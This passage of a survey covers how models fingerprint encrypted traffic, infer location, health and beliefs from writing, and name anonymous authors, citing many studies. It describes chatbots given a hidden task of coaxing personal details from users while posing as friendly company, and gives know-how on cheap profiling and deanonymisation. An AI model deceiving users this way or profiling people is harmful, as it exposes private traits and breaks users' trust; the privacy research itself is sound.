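Well-encrypted bytes look random, so a model should not be able to predict hidden ones from their neighbours. Lin and colleagues suggested that real ciphers are not perfectly random and leave faint patterns. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, found a simpler explanation in how researchers had divided the data.

Earlier studies that classified single packets assigned packets to the training and test sets at random, so packets from one flow appeared in both. TCP, the protocol that keeps most web traffic in order, numbers the bytes of each flow from a random starting point, so packets from the same flow have similar sequence numbers. They often have similar timestamps too. A model can learn that packets numbered around a certain value belong to a certain website, and then recognise the rest of the flow in the test set. This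 would fail in real use, where the flows would be new.

The table gives ET-BERT's accuracy at naming the website behind a single packet, out of 120.

| How Zhao and colleagues ran the test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| Packets split at random, pretraining erased | 97.1% |
| Packets split at random, sequence numbers and timestamps scrambled in the test set only | 19.5% |
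| Packets split at random, sequence numbers and timestamps removed from both sets | 52.2% |
| Each flow kept entirely in one set | 28.0% |
| Each flow kept entirely in one set, pretrained part left unchanged | 10.9% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the idea that pretraining helps, because the model did just as well when it started from random values. The last row is a test of what the model learned in pretraining, because only a small classifier on top of it was trained on the labels.

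Internet addresses also inflate scores. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest on hand-picked header fields, with no flow split between the training and test sets. Its F1 score was 78.0% with internet addresses and 39.4% without them. A real observer can see the server's address, so using it is sometimes legitimate. But a classifier that has memorised addresses shows little about what traffic patterns reveal, and is of little use when many sites share an address.

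Zhao and colleagues made their test hard by cutting the training data until every website had as many examples as the rarest one, and by classifying single packets, which carry little information. ET-BERT reached 55.3% with the first five packets of each flow, and did better still with the original, larger training set. The best pretrained model, netFound, reached 90.8% on whole flows. Its designers trained it mainly on packet headers, sizes and timing, with only the first 12 bytes of each packet's contents.

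None of these tests included TrafficLLM. Cui and colleagues masked addresses and ports, but Zhao and colleagues showed that this is not enough when packets from one flow are in both the training and test sets. On a random split, their random forest still scored 92.6% without addresses, mostly by using sequence numbers and similar fields.

### What the corrected tests found

*Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one byte predicts another. The relationship was close to zero in the encrypted parts of packets, but neighbouring bytes were clearly related in the parts that TLS leaves readable.

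They also found a flaw in ET-BERT's pretraining exercise. The byte pairs overlap, so when the model has to guess a hidden pair, both bytes are visible in the neighbouring pairs. The model can copy them without learning anything about traffic.

Liu and colleagues built a model that reads single bytes. They trained it with addresses and ports hidden, and they did not split any flow between data sets. Its F1 score on the 120 websites was 89.2%, compared with 60.0% for ET-BERT and 58.5% for the best simple classifier. Pretraining can evidently help when designers match it to the readable parts of the traffic.

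They shuffled the contents of some packets to find out where the signal was. Shuffling the first packet kept from each flow, which can contain the server's partly readable reply in the TLS handshake, cut accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%. Shuffling the other four cut it only to 89.0%. The accuracy that remains after shuffling must come from the headers and the pattern of packets. *When Handshakes Go Dark*, another study from November 2026, found that once the site's name is removed, most of the useful signal in strongly encrypted website traffic is in the sequence of packets.

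On single packets from Tor, the new model's F1 score was 25.8%, and ET-BERT's was 19.3%. Cui and colleagues had reported 98.1% for ET-BERT on data from the same public collection, although the two groups prepared it differently. The low scores are compatible with the 92% recall that Shadbeh and colleagues measured, because their classifier used the directions of up to 5,000 cells from a whole page load. Liu and colleagues used the contents of one packet at a time, and Tor packets contain almost no readable information.

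The new model also reached 94.5% accuracy on a commercial collection of traffic from 165 apps. Its F1 score, averaged so that every app counts equally, was 51.3%. It therefore recognised common apps reliably but many rare ones badly.

### General-purpose models reading traffic logs

A chatbot-style model can also take a traffic log as text, with no special training. In *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?*, Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models extracts from a public recording of harmless traffic and asked 19 factual questions about their contents, such as which ports appeared most often or which connections had failed. The models gave fewer wrong answers when the researchers first filtered the log to the relevant protocol. The researchers did not ask the models to infer anything about a person.

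*DoHFuse* calls large language models "currently unsuitable" for fingerprinting, partly because they were trained on text and the data are sequences of numbers. Models that explain their classifications can also make errors harder to spot. *Multimodal Reasoning with LLM for Encrypted Traffic Interpretation* (2026) describes a system that labels traffic and writes a report on the evidence. In one case it labelled a file transfer over Tor as web browsing and gave reasons that fitted the wrong label, so an investigator who read only the report would have had little reason to doubt it.

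### Health, beliefs and location

Researchers have shown that an observer can often tell which page, site or app someone is using if it is on a list the observer has prepared. They did not infer a real person's illness, religion or politics from web traffic in any of the studies above. Doing so would be an extrapolation, though sometimes a small one. Someone who opens a dialysis clinic's appointment page may well be a patient, but could also be a relative or a nurse.

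The observer may also misidentify the page, since most alarms can be false when visits to the monitored pages are rare. Classifiers recognise rare apps badly, and these probably include apps for a rare illness or a small religious group. The risk is greatest for someone already under suspicion, because the observer then has a reason to expect the visit.

An observer can usually locate a user without fingerprinting. An IP address gives a rough location, and an internet provider knows where its customer's line is. Tor and VPNs hide the user's address from the website, but not from an observer at the user's end of the connection.

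In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) came closest to inferring a trait of the person directly. They had language model agents play 15 personas, such as a bargain hunter or a cautious reader, on ten real websites. A classifier that saw only the sizes, directions and timing of 1,000 consecutive packets identified the persona about 84% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. They used agents partly because real people's browsing is difficult to record and label, and they do not claim that agents fully imitate human behaviour. Each agent followed a written profile, so its habits were probably more consistent than a person's. None of the personas represented an illness or a belief.

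## Location, health and beliefs inferred from writing

People's posts often contain clues to where they live, how old they are and how they vote. In published tests, the evidence that language models can infer personal attributes from text is strongest for location and weakest for religion and physical health.

### From a clue to a guess

Take an invented post from a pseudonymous account:

> I'd to get the messages in at dinnertime and the subway was shut again, so that was me walking home in the rain with two bags. My youngest starts primary one in August and I've still not bought her a blazer.

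The writer doesn't name a town, but "the messages" means the shopping in Scotland and parts of Ireland, and "primary one" is the first year of school in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Northern Irish schools usually go back in September, which leaves Scotland. Glasgow is the only Scottish city with an underground railway, but "subway" can also mean a pedestrian underpass in Britain, so the writer could instead live in Edinburgh or Dundee. The writer has a child of about five and at least one older child, which suggests an age between the late twenties and the mid-forties.

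A language model can do the same in a single pass. Given a person's posts and a list of attributes, it returns a few guesses for each attribute, with the most likely first. For this post, a sensible list for location would be Glasgow, Edinburgh and Dundee. Nobody has to train the model for the task, because its training text already covered dialects and school terms. Earlier software for profiling authors needed labelled examples of each attribute, and most of it inferred only age and sex.

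The model also draws on statistics about groups of people. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Memorization* using census records instead of writing. They gave GPT-4 a few details about a New York resident born abroad, such as district, income and citizenship, and asked it to guess a missing one. GPT-4 guessed place of birth, income and sex nearly as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 such records.

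### The Reddit study

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, posted between 2012 and early 2016 in 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves to avoid giving personal data to contractors. They recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to infer. They could see the forum names and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the text and dates of the comments.

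GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. The second figure is inflated because about a quarter of the labels were for sex, which had only two possible answers, so three guesses were almost certain to include the right one. Bigger models did better, with the smallest Llama 2 model reaching 51% and the largest 66%.

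Two researchers spent a week labelling the profiles, a total of 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. That is roughly four cents a profile, compared with more than four dollars for the researchers. GPT-4's time was shorter partly because the program sent eight requests at a time, but anyone profiling thousands of people would run it that way.

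### What human labels can show

Human readers labelled an attribute only where they found a clue to it. Their 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people). GPT-4's score of 85.5% therefore applies only to facts that a careful reader could already infer. The study does not measure how well GPT-4 would do on the rest, where the clues may be missing or too subtle for the labellers to notice.

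The labels also record what readers believed about a stranger. When a second researcher checked part of the data, the two researchers agreed on 222 of the 246 facts that both felt sure of, and strongly disagreed on only seven. They read the clues similarly, but both could have been wrong about the person, and GPT-4 could have made the same mistake. In a separate test with independent labels, GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 1,715 of 1,900 Twitter users, or about 90%. The best program in a 2018 competition, trained for the task, scored 82% on a different sample from the same source.

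Staab and colleagues did not publish the Reddit profiles, to avoid exposing the people in them, so other researchers could not check the results or test defences on the same data. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 300 fictional people, and language model agents played these characters in simulated Reddit threads, producing 7,823 comments. The agents were instructed not to state their attributes openly. Forty volunteers judged a mixture of these and real Reddit comments, and told them apart correctly only 51.9% of the time.

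Every character has a written profile, so Yukhymenko and colleagues could check a human reader's inferences against the profiles. The inferences matched 83% of the time, and the researchers discarded the labels that didn't match, which left 1,110. This makes the dataset cleaner but also easier in one respect, because it leaves out cases where the clues mislead a careful reader.

GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, about ten points less than on Reddit. The drop was similar for all 18 models the researchers tested, so the models ranked in the same order. The researchers attributed part of the drop to real people sometimes stating their age or city outright, which the characters in SynthPAI were not supposed to do.

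### Long histories and single posts

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could infer age and sex from 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users, taken from an existing dataset called PANDORA. The users had reported both facts in their flair, a tag beside the username, and the researchers removed comments that stated either one outright. When GPT-4o read each person's whole history at once, it was right 92.1% of the time on the two facts combined, although seven histories were too long for it to process. The researchers' own system, which turns the comments into a network of linked facts and then looks up each attribute, handled every user and was right about age 80.8% of the time and sex 88.5% of the time. The researchers counted an age range as correct if it contained the true age, which is generous when the range is wide.

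The researchers also traced each guess to its sources. In the median case, the comments that the system cited as evidence made up 2.6% of a person's history for age and 3.1% for sex. GPT-4o inferred the attribute 51.9% of the time from the cited comments alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of randomly chosen comments.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test as a side experiment in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*. They asked models to infer nine characteristics of a Twitter user from a single post, using 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had answered a YouGov survey about themselves. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused most of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered, but for most characteristics it did no better than always guessing the most common group.

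The table compares the results. The last column gives the score for always naming the commonest group in brackets.

| Fact | Real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 (Staab and colleagues) | Synthetic profiles, GPT-4 (Yukhymenko and colleagues) | One real tweet, Claude (Pagan and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 69% (54%) |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | Not tested |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | No better (60%) |
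| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | Not tested |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | No better (26%) |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | Not tested |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | No better (37%) |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | No better (30%) |

Differences in the amount and selection of text can reconcile these results. The tweets averaged 92 characters. If only one comment in forty bears on a person's age, a single tweet will usually contain no clue to it, while a history of several hundred comments will contain about a dozen. Staab and colleagues also chose forums where clues were likely and scored only the facts for which readers had found one.

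The models in these tests are much weaker than the best ones now available. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that newer versions in the same family made better inferences, so today's models would probably do better on long histories, though they still couldn't infer anything from a tweet that contains no clues.

### Location, age and income

The evidence is strongest for location. Without a list of places to choose from, GPT-4 named the right one 86% of the time on Reddit and 80% on the synthetic profiles. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanked out place names, among other details, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right from slang and local customs. *Beyond PII* (2025) likewise warns that tools which flag names and cities do little about indirect clues such as a landmark. How often people give such clues depends on what they are talking about.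 Staab and colleagues could label a location for only about half of the profiles, even though their list of forums included dozens devoted to particular cities, states and countries.

There is good evidence that models can infer a person's age from a long history of their writing. The Reddit study counted a guess as right if it fell within five years of the labelled age. A clue can date an event without showing exactly how old the writer was, and a model may then give an age estimate that is too precise. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyses a post that mentions an industrial district, the price of karak tea, and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The district and the tea point to Doha. The analysis also estimates the writer's age at 28 to 33, but somebody who was at school in 2010 could be from about 21 to 34.

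Income is the least reliable of the three inferences. GPT-4 was 62.5% accurate on Reddit, but this was measured on only 40 labels, each a researcher's estimate of which of five income bands a stranger belonged to. Given single tweets, Claude did no better than always naming the most common band. People rarely mention what they earn, and an occupation or a complaint about rent fits a wide range of salaries.

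### Political and religious belief

The best evidence on inferring beliefs from writing concerns American party politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and 1,992 Reddit users labelled by whether they were popular in r/Conservative or r/democrats. GPT-4o read each person's texts separately, named a party for each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers predicted each person's party by majority vote over the texts with the highest confidence.

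The model could infer little about a person's political leaning from a single text. Its F1 score was 64.7% on Debate.org and 62.4% on Reddit, where random guessing would score 50%. Combining the texts on which the model was most confident for each person raised the score to 68.5% on Debate.org and 79.9% on Reddit, even with political topics left out. On Debate.org, arguments about religion were nearly as revealing as arguments about politics (74.2% against 75.0%), and arguments about science and health came close to 70%. Sports, music, fashion and films were less revealing. Some of the signal came from cultural references that have become politically associated, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

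This was an easy version of the problem because the model had only two parties to choose from and the Reddit users were people whom committed partisans had upvoted. In the YouGov sample, by contrast, 29% called themselves independents and 31% placed themselves in the centre. Claude named the right position on a five-point ideological scale for 35% of the tweets, while always answering "centre" would have been right for 31%. On party, it did no better than always giving the most common answer.

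Researchers have studied religion much less. Claude could not tell how religious the YouGov respondents were from a single tweet. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) reports moderate accuracy overall, with religion, politics and science the easiest to predict, but its models were given a person's demographics or earlier stated opinions and did not have to infer them from that person's writing. None of these studies tests whether a model can infer a real person's faith from a long run of ordinary posts. This is plausible, since people mention fasts, festivals and religious services in passing.

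### Mental health

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) examined what a single chatbot conversation reveals. They drew 240 profiles from an American health survey, split equally among people in low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, instructed to treat personal details as private, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and made up to three guesses about each of 21 attributes.

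The model found enough evidence to guess at about nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. It identified past or current mental health conditions in 234 of the 240 conversations and was correct in 94.9% of those. For the severity of distress, its first guess was right 64.8% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. One of its three guesses was right 99.6% of the time, but this figure is less informative because the scale had only three levels.

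Real people seem to be more guarded. Wang and colleagues compared their conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found about the same number of attributes in each, but a different mixture. Clues to how severely someone was depressed appeared in 85.8% of the synthetic conversations and 27.4% of the real ones. The researchers estimate exposure by multiplying how often an attribute comes up by how often the model gets it right:

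exposure = disclosure rate × accuracy

For severity of depression, multiplying the disclosure rate in the synthetic sessions by the accuracy gives 0.858 × 0.728, or about 62%. With the disclosure rate from the real sessions, the result would be 0.274 × 0.728, or about 20%, if the accuracy stayed the same. Nobody could measure accuracy on the real sessions, because the transcripts don't include the patients' details. The figures for age and sex are too low instead, because real patients revealed both far more often than the synthetic ones.

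The study also mixes inferred facts with facts that people state outright. Someone who tells a chatbot about their therapist has disclosed that they are in counselling, so a model doesn't have to infer it. Detecting depression in someone who writes about football or gardening would be harder. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found signs of depression, stress and suicidal thoughts in text, but their own experiment doesn't test whether a model can detect them in writing about unrelated subjects.

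### Physical health

Physical illness is the least well measured. It came up in one of Wang and colleagues' 240 conversations. Staab and colleagues' eight attributes do not include health, so SynthPAI, which copied the list, has no health labels either.

The most direct evidence comes from messages that an AI assistant writes for someone. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the stored records of fictional users and asked them to answer routine requests about hotels, travel and meals. One set of records hinted at a sensitive fact, such as type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, a religion or financial distress. A second language model received only the request and the reply, and guessed what the user might be keeping private. The clues were ordinary details, such as a request to go light on salt, which suggests high blood pressure, or a request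 for blackout curtains and a room away from the lifts, which suggests insomnia.

When told to protect the user's privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never named the sensitive fact. A second model still included it among its three guesses in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively, after the researchers subtracted the rate at which it guessed the fact when the records held no such hint. They counted a leak if any of five drafts revealed the fact, so a single message would leak less often. The percentages are averages that cover religion and money as well as illness.

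These users are fictional, and the ones without a sensitive record had no reason to ask for unsalted food or a quiet room, whereas many healthy people do make such requests. Suppose that 2% of a forum's members have some condition, and that a model correctly flags 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. By the precision formula given earlier, 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.049), only about 22% of the people it flags have the condition. No published test of health inference from writing gives the real figures for this calculation.

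### Stereotypes and confident mistakes

Most of these studies reward guessing. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) sets out the attacker's objective formally, as choosing the model and the prompt to maximise

E[ Σⱼ 𝟙(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) ]

where yⱼ is the true value of attribute j, ŷⱼ is the model's guess, and 𝟙 is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A wrong answer scores 0, and so does no answer. A model that always guesses therefore does at least as well as one that admits ignorance, and the scores say nothing about the people it got wrong.

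Claude was much less accurate at inferring race for non-White authors. It named the right race for 79% of the YouGov tweets, but 79% of the authors were White, so always answering "White" would have been as accurate. It recognised 96% of White authors, 22% of Hispanic authors, 17% of Black authors and at most 3% of Asian, mixed-race and other authors. In effect, it answered "White" unless the tweet strongly suggested otherwise.

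Inferring the writer's sex from the invented post about the blazer is similar. Nothing in the post shows whether the writer is the child's mother or father. A model that has to answer may well choose the mother, because its training text contains more mothers than fathers buying school uniforms. It would often be right for that reason, but it would misdescribe the fathers who do the shopping.

A model's confidence partly indicates whether it is right. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts it was least sure about and scored above 80% on those it was surest about. A substantial share of its most confident answers were still wrong, and a reader who sees only a single name, party or diagnosis cannot tell whether it is one of the errors. Wrongly inferring that an applicant is pregnant or Muslim can do as much harm as inferring it correctly, and the applicant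 may never learn of the guess or have a chance to deny it.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from people's ChatGPT histories, and had 18 regular users rate 215 inferences about themselves. The users rated 77.2% as accurate and another 10.2% as both wrong and uncomfortable to read. In one case the tool had treated details from a job advert the user had pasted in as facts about the user. In another it had inferred a lasting habit from a single request. The sample wasn't random, because participants had picked half the inferences for standing out, and people may accept vague descriptions of their own personality too easily. But people are better judges of their own feelings and beliefs than any outside reader is.

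A model can also treat groups differently without naming them. In Pagan and colleagues' main experiment, three models ranked tweets from the text alone, and for all three, tweets by Black authors made up a smaller share of the selections than of the pool. When the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the shortfall remained statistically significant only for Claude. The researchers could not rule out that the models picked up on characteristics without reporting them when asked.

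### Chatbots that ask the questions

A chatbot can ask questions that draw out more clues than a person's forum posts contain. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose stated task was to be good company and whose hidden task was to find out the user's location, age and sex. After each message, it updated a private summary of what it had learned and asked a friendly question chosen to narrow down the answers. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 fictional users, the chatbot's first guess was right 60.3% of the time for location and 49.6% for age. For sex it was right 67.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

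The researchers used simulated users because they thought it unethical to try this on people without their knowledge. Zhan and Such (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, later ran a randomised trial with 502 participants. Chatbots designed to draw out personal information, using different strategies, obtained significantly more of it than harmless ones. The most effective strategies exploited people's tendency to confide in someone who seems to be listening, and participants did not see these chatbots as especially risky. The trial measured only what people disclosed, not what a model could have inferred from their answers.

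An ordinary chatbot collects much of the same material without any hidden task, particularly if it has a memory of earlier conversations. Monteiro and colleagues used only chat histories that people had built up by asking for help with work, study and family life. Fourteen of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman did not dispute that she might be socially isolated, but she was unsettled because she had never expected the system to work that out from what she had typed.

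## Naming the author of an anonymous text

A post that reveals its writer is a parent in Glasgow still leaves thousands of possible writers. Authorship attribution tries to work out from the text itself which of them wrote it. Until recently, this required a list of suspects and samples of each suspect's writing. The newest language models can often identify the writer without either, provided the writer has already published a lot.

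### Stylometry

Stylometry is the measurement of writing habits. Its best-known early success was with the *Federalist Papers*, essays arguing for the American constitution that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve essays. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted small, common words in essays whose authors they knew. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison hardly ever used it. The word counts in the disputed essays matched Madison's.

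Small words work well because writers choose them without thinking and need them whatever the subject. A measure called Burrows' Delta, from 2002, combines many of them:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here n is the number of words counted, and zᵢ(A) is how many standard deviations text A's use of word i lies above or below the average of all the texts. Suppose the average text contains "upon" once per thousand words, with a standard deviation of one. A text that uses it three times per thousand words has a z of 2, a text that never uses it has a z of −1, and the word adds 3 to the sum. The candidate with the smallest Δ is the best match.

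Some candidate always has the smallest Δ, even if the real author is not on the list. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) therefore separates three tasks. In closed-set attribution, the list certainly includes the author, while in open-set attribution it may not. In verification, the analyst decides whether a single suspect wrote the text. All three tasks start with one or more suspects. For example, a newspaper already suspected J. K. Rowling when the computer scientist Patrick Juola supplied evidence in 2013 that she was the crime novelist Robert Galbraith.

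### One text and no suspects

If a language model read much of a person's signed work during training, it already has samples to compare with an anonymous text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested how well a model could name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. The model returned a name, the observations that supported it and a level of confidence. The researchers removed bylines, biographies and acknowledgements, but kept indirect clues such as citations of the writer's own papers.

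A model could pass this test if it had already seen the text with its author's name attached. To prevent that, the researchers collected 18,677 texts that either had a confidential author or appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Of these, 15,136 were reviews written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers judge submitted papers anonymously. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one became public. Hal Daumé, a co-author of the study, had co-chaired the conference's programme and had ethical approval to analyse the reviews. He ran this part alone, so his colleagues never saw them, and the model companies received the text without names.

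The table shows how often each model named the right person, or the right username on Reddit. For research papers, any co-author counted.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
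| Reviews lent by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| New language-research papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Signed reviews in open-review journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

These have no simple chance level for comparison, since the model could have named anyone alive. For the ICML reviews, a random guess among the conference's reviewers would be right about once in three thousand attempts.

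Of the five models tested, Fable 5.2 was best on every kind of text, and DeepSeek's, the only one with downloadable weights, could barely do the task. Fable 5.2's lead may come partly from settings, because the researchers ran each model at its maker's default, and Fable 5.2's default allows more reasoning than those of Opus 5.5, Argon and Sol. Still, its Reddit score was nearly double that of Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

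Only Opus 5.5 is certain not to have been trained on any of the public texts, because Fable 5.2 came out in November, after the researchers had finished collecting them. This matters less because Fable 5.2 scored highest on the two sets of confidential reviews.

The percentages are shares of texts, so people who write more count for more. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the user behind 31% of comments, but the average across the 860 users was 24%, and it never named 74% of the users. The researchers kept only comments with at least 200 words of the author's own text, from 32 forums chosen for long posts. Most Reddit comments are far shorter, so the 31% doesn't measure the risk to a typical comment.

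The researchers estimate that the experiments on human authors cost about $2,700 in model fees, or roughly three cents per guess, though their estimate is incomplete.

### Who the models recognise

The ICML figure is an average over people the model nearly always names and people it never names. This is clearest on Reddit, where Desai and colleagues grouped the comments by how many posts and comments the user had made in the same forum over the twelve months to May 2026.

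| User's activity in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum and 13% in an anthropology forum. Desai and colleagues suspect that AI companies train models on more text from programming forums because it helps the models learn to write code.

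In fiction too, better-known writers were easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by writers with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, 50% of stories by writers with between 1,000 and 10,000 ratings, and all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000.

The most useful predictor of whether a model could name a writer was how familiar the model said the writer's name was. Each model was given only a name or username, without any text, and rated its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's rating was higher for an account it could identify than for one it couldn't about 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the user's activity. One model's ratings also predicted which writers a different company's model would name, which suggests that the ratings reflect how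 much a person has written in public and are not just a quirk of one model.

Academic standing only weakly predicted Fable 5.2's success at identifying ICML reviewers, with correlations of 0.11 for a reviewer's number of citations and 0.13 for number of papers. The correlation was higher, at 0.31, for how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a public collection of training text. Desai and colleagues conclude that exposure in the training data is the common cause. This is plausible, but they could not inspect what the companies trained on, so their evidence is only correlational.

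The method fails almost completely for writers unfamiliar to the models. Fable 5.2 tried to name the author of each Reddit comment five times. It was right all five times on 93% of comments by the 39 users most familiar to it, and on 0.4% of comments by unfamiliar users. More reasoning helped mainly with slightly familiar users, for whom accuracy rose from about 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to about 44% at the highest. For unfamiliar users, it rose from zero to 8%.

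This method poses little danger to most people, such as those who post a few times a year under no name that a model has seen elsewhere. Identification rates also differ within a single profession, though by less. Among six researchers who lent their reviews, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior 66% of the time and the other four 23% of the time.

The models read the ICML reviews six years after they were written, when six more years of the reviewers' papers and posts were available for training. Some of the reviewers were probably obscure students in 2020. A text that is safely anonymous when its author sends it can therefore become traceable later, if the author becomes better known or the models improve.

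### Short texts and AI-written texts

Every model did better on longer texts. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about thirty stories. Among reviews lent by six researchers, it identified who wrote 68% of ordinary reviews but 31% of meta-reviews, the shorter notes a senior reviewer writes to sum up the others' opinions. Two people wrote all the meta-reviews, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

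AI-written text was a bigger obstacle. Desai and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the 1,559 journal reviews, and it labelled 770 of them AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those, compared with 24% of the reviews Pangram labelled mixed and 45% of those it labelled human. Leaving out the AI-labelled reviews raises the score for journal reviews in the first table from 21% to 39%, so the low score is largely due to how many reviewers now have a chatbot write for them. Almost nobody could have done that in 2020, which probably helps explain why the ICML reviews were easier to attribute.

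Papers that Pangram labelled AI-written were also harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 13% of them, compared with 85% of those labelled human, though the samples were only 30 and 34 papers. When a chatbot drafts a text, it replaces many of the writing habits that would identify its user. Having a chatbot paraphrase a finished text gives weaker protection, and familiar authors remain easier to name.

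### Topic, style and citations

A sceptic could object that the model is guessing from the paper's topic rather than recognising anybody's writing, since few people work on any narrow problem and the author is probably one of them.

Citations are the most obvious clue of this kind, because reviewers sometimes recommend their own work. They did so in only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those, compared with 17% of the rest. Those 106 reviews account for only about a quarter of the model's correct answers on the journal reviews.

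To measure the effect of topic, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled human-written and gave Opus 5.5 less and less information about each. They asked it who wrote the paper when it had the full text, and who works on the problem when it had only an abstract or keywords. They counted a success if either of the two names it gave was a co-author.

| What Opus 5.5 received | A co-author named |
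| --- | --- |
| Five keywords for the topic | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full main text | 76% |

The contrast was much sharper for reviews. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself, so it was not simply naming the usual expert.

But neither test isolates style, because a full review contains its writer's technical opinions, complaints and favourite references as well as punctuation and phrasing. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of one signed review for a Nature journal, with 27% confidence. Its answer cited his description of himself as mainly a wellbeing researcher, his specialist's view of whether countries become happier as they get richer, and his British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. The view on happiness narrowed the candidates to a few people,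 and the spelling and syntax ruled out most of them.

Fable 5.2's explanations mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research more often when it identified an ICML reviewer correctly, and the layout of the review more often when it was wrong. These explanations may not describe how the model actually reached its guesses.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models only the topic of a paper, in the form of its title and abstract, and five names, one of which was the paper's last author. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, ranked the right name first 42% of the time, about twice the chance rate. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time, which is worse than chance, so something about the task or its scoring probably misled them.

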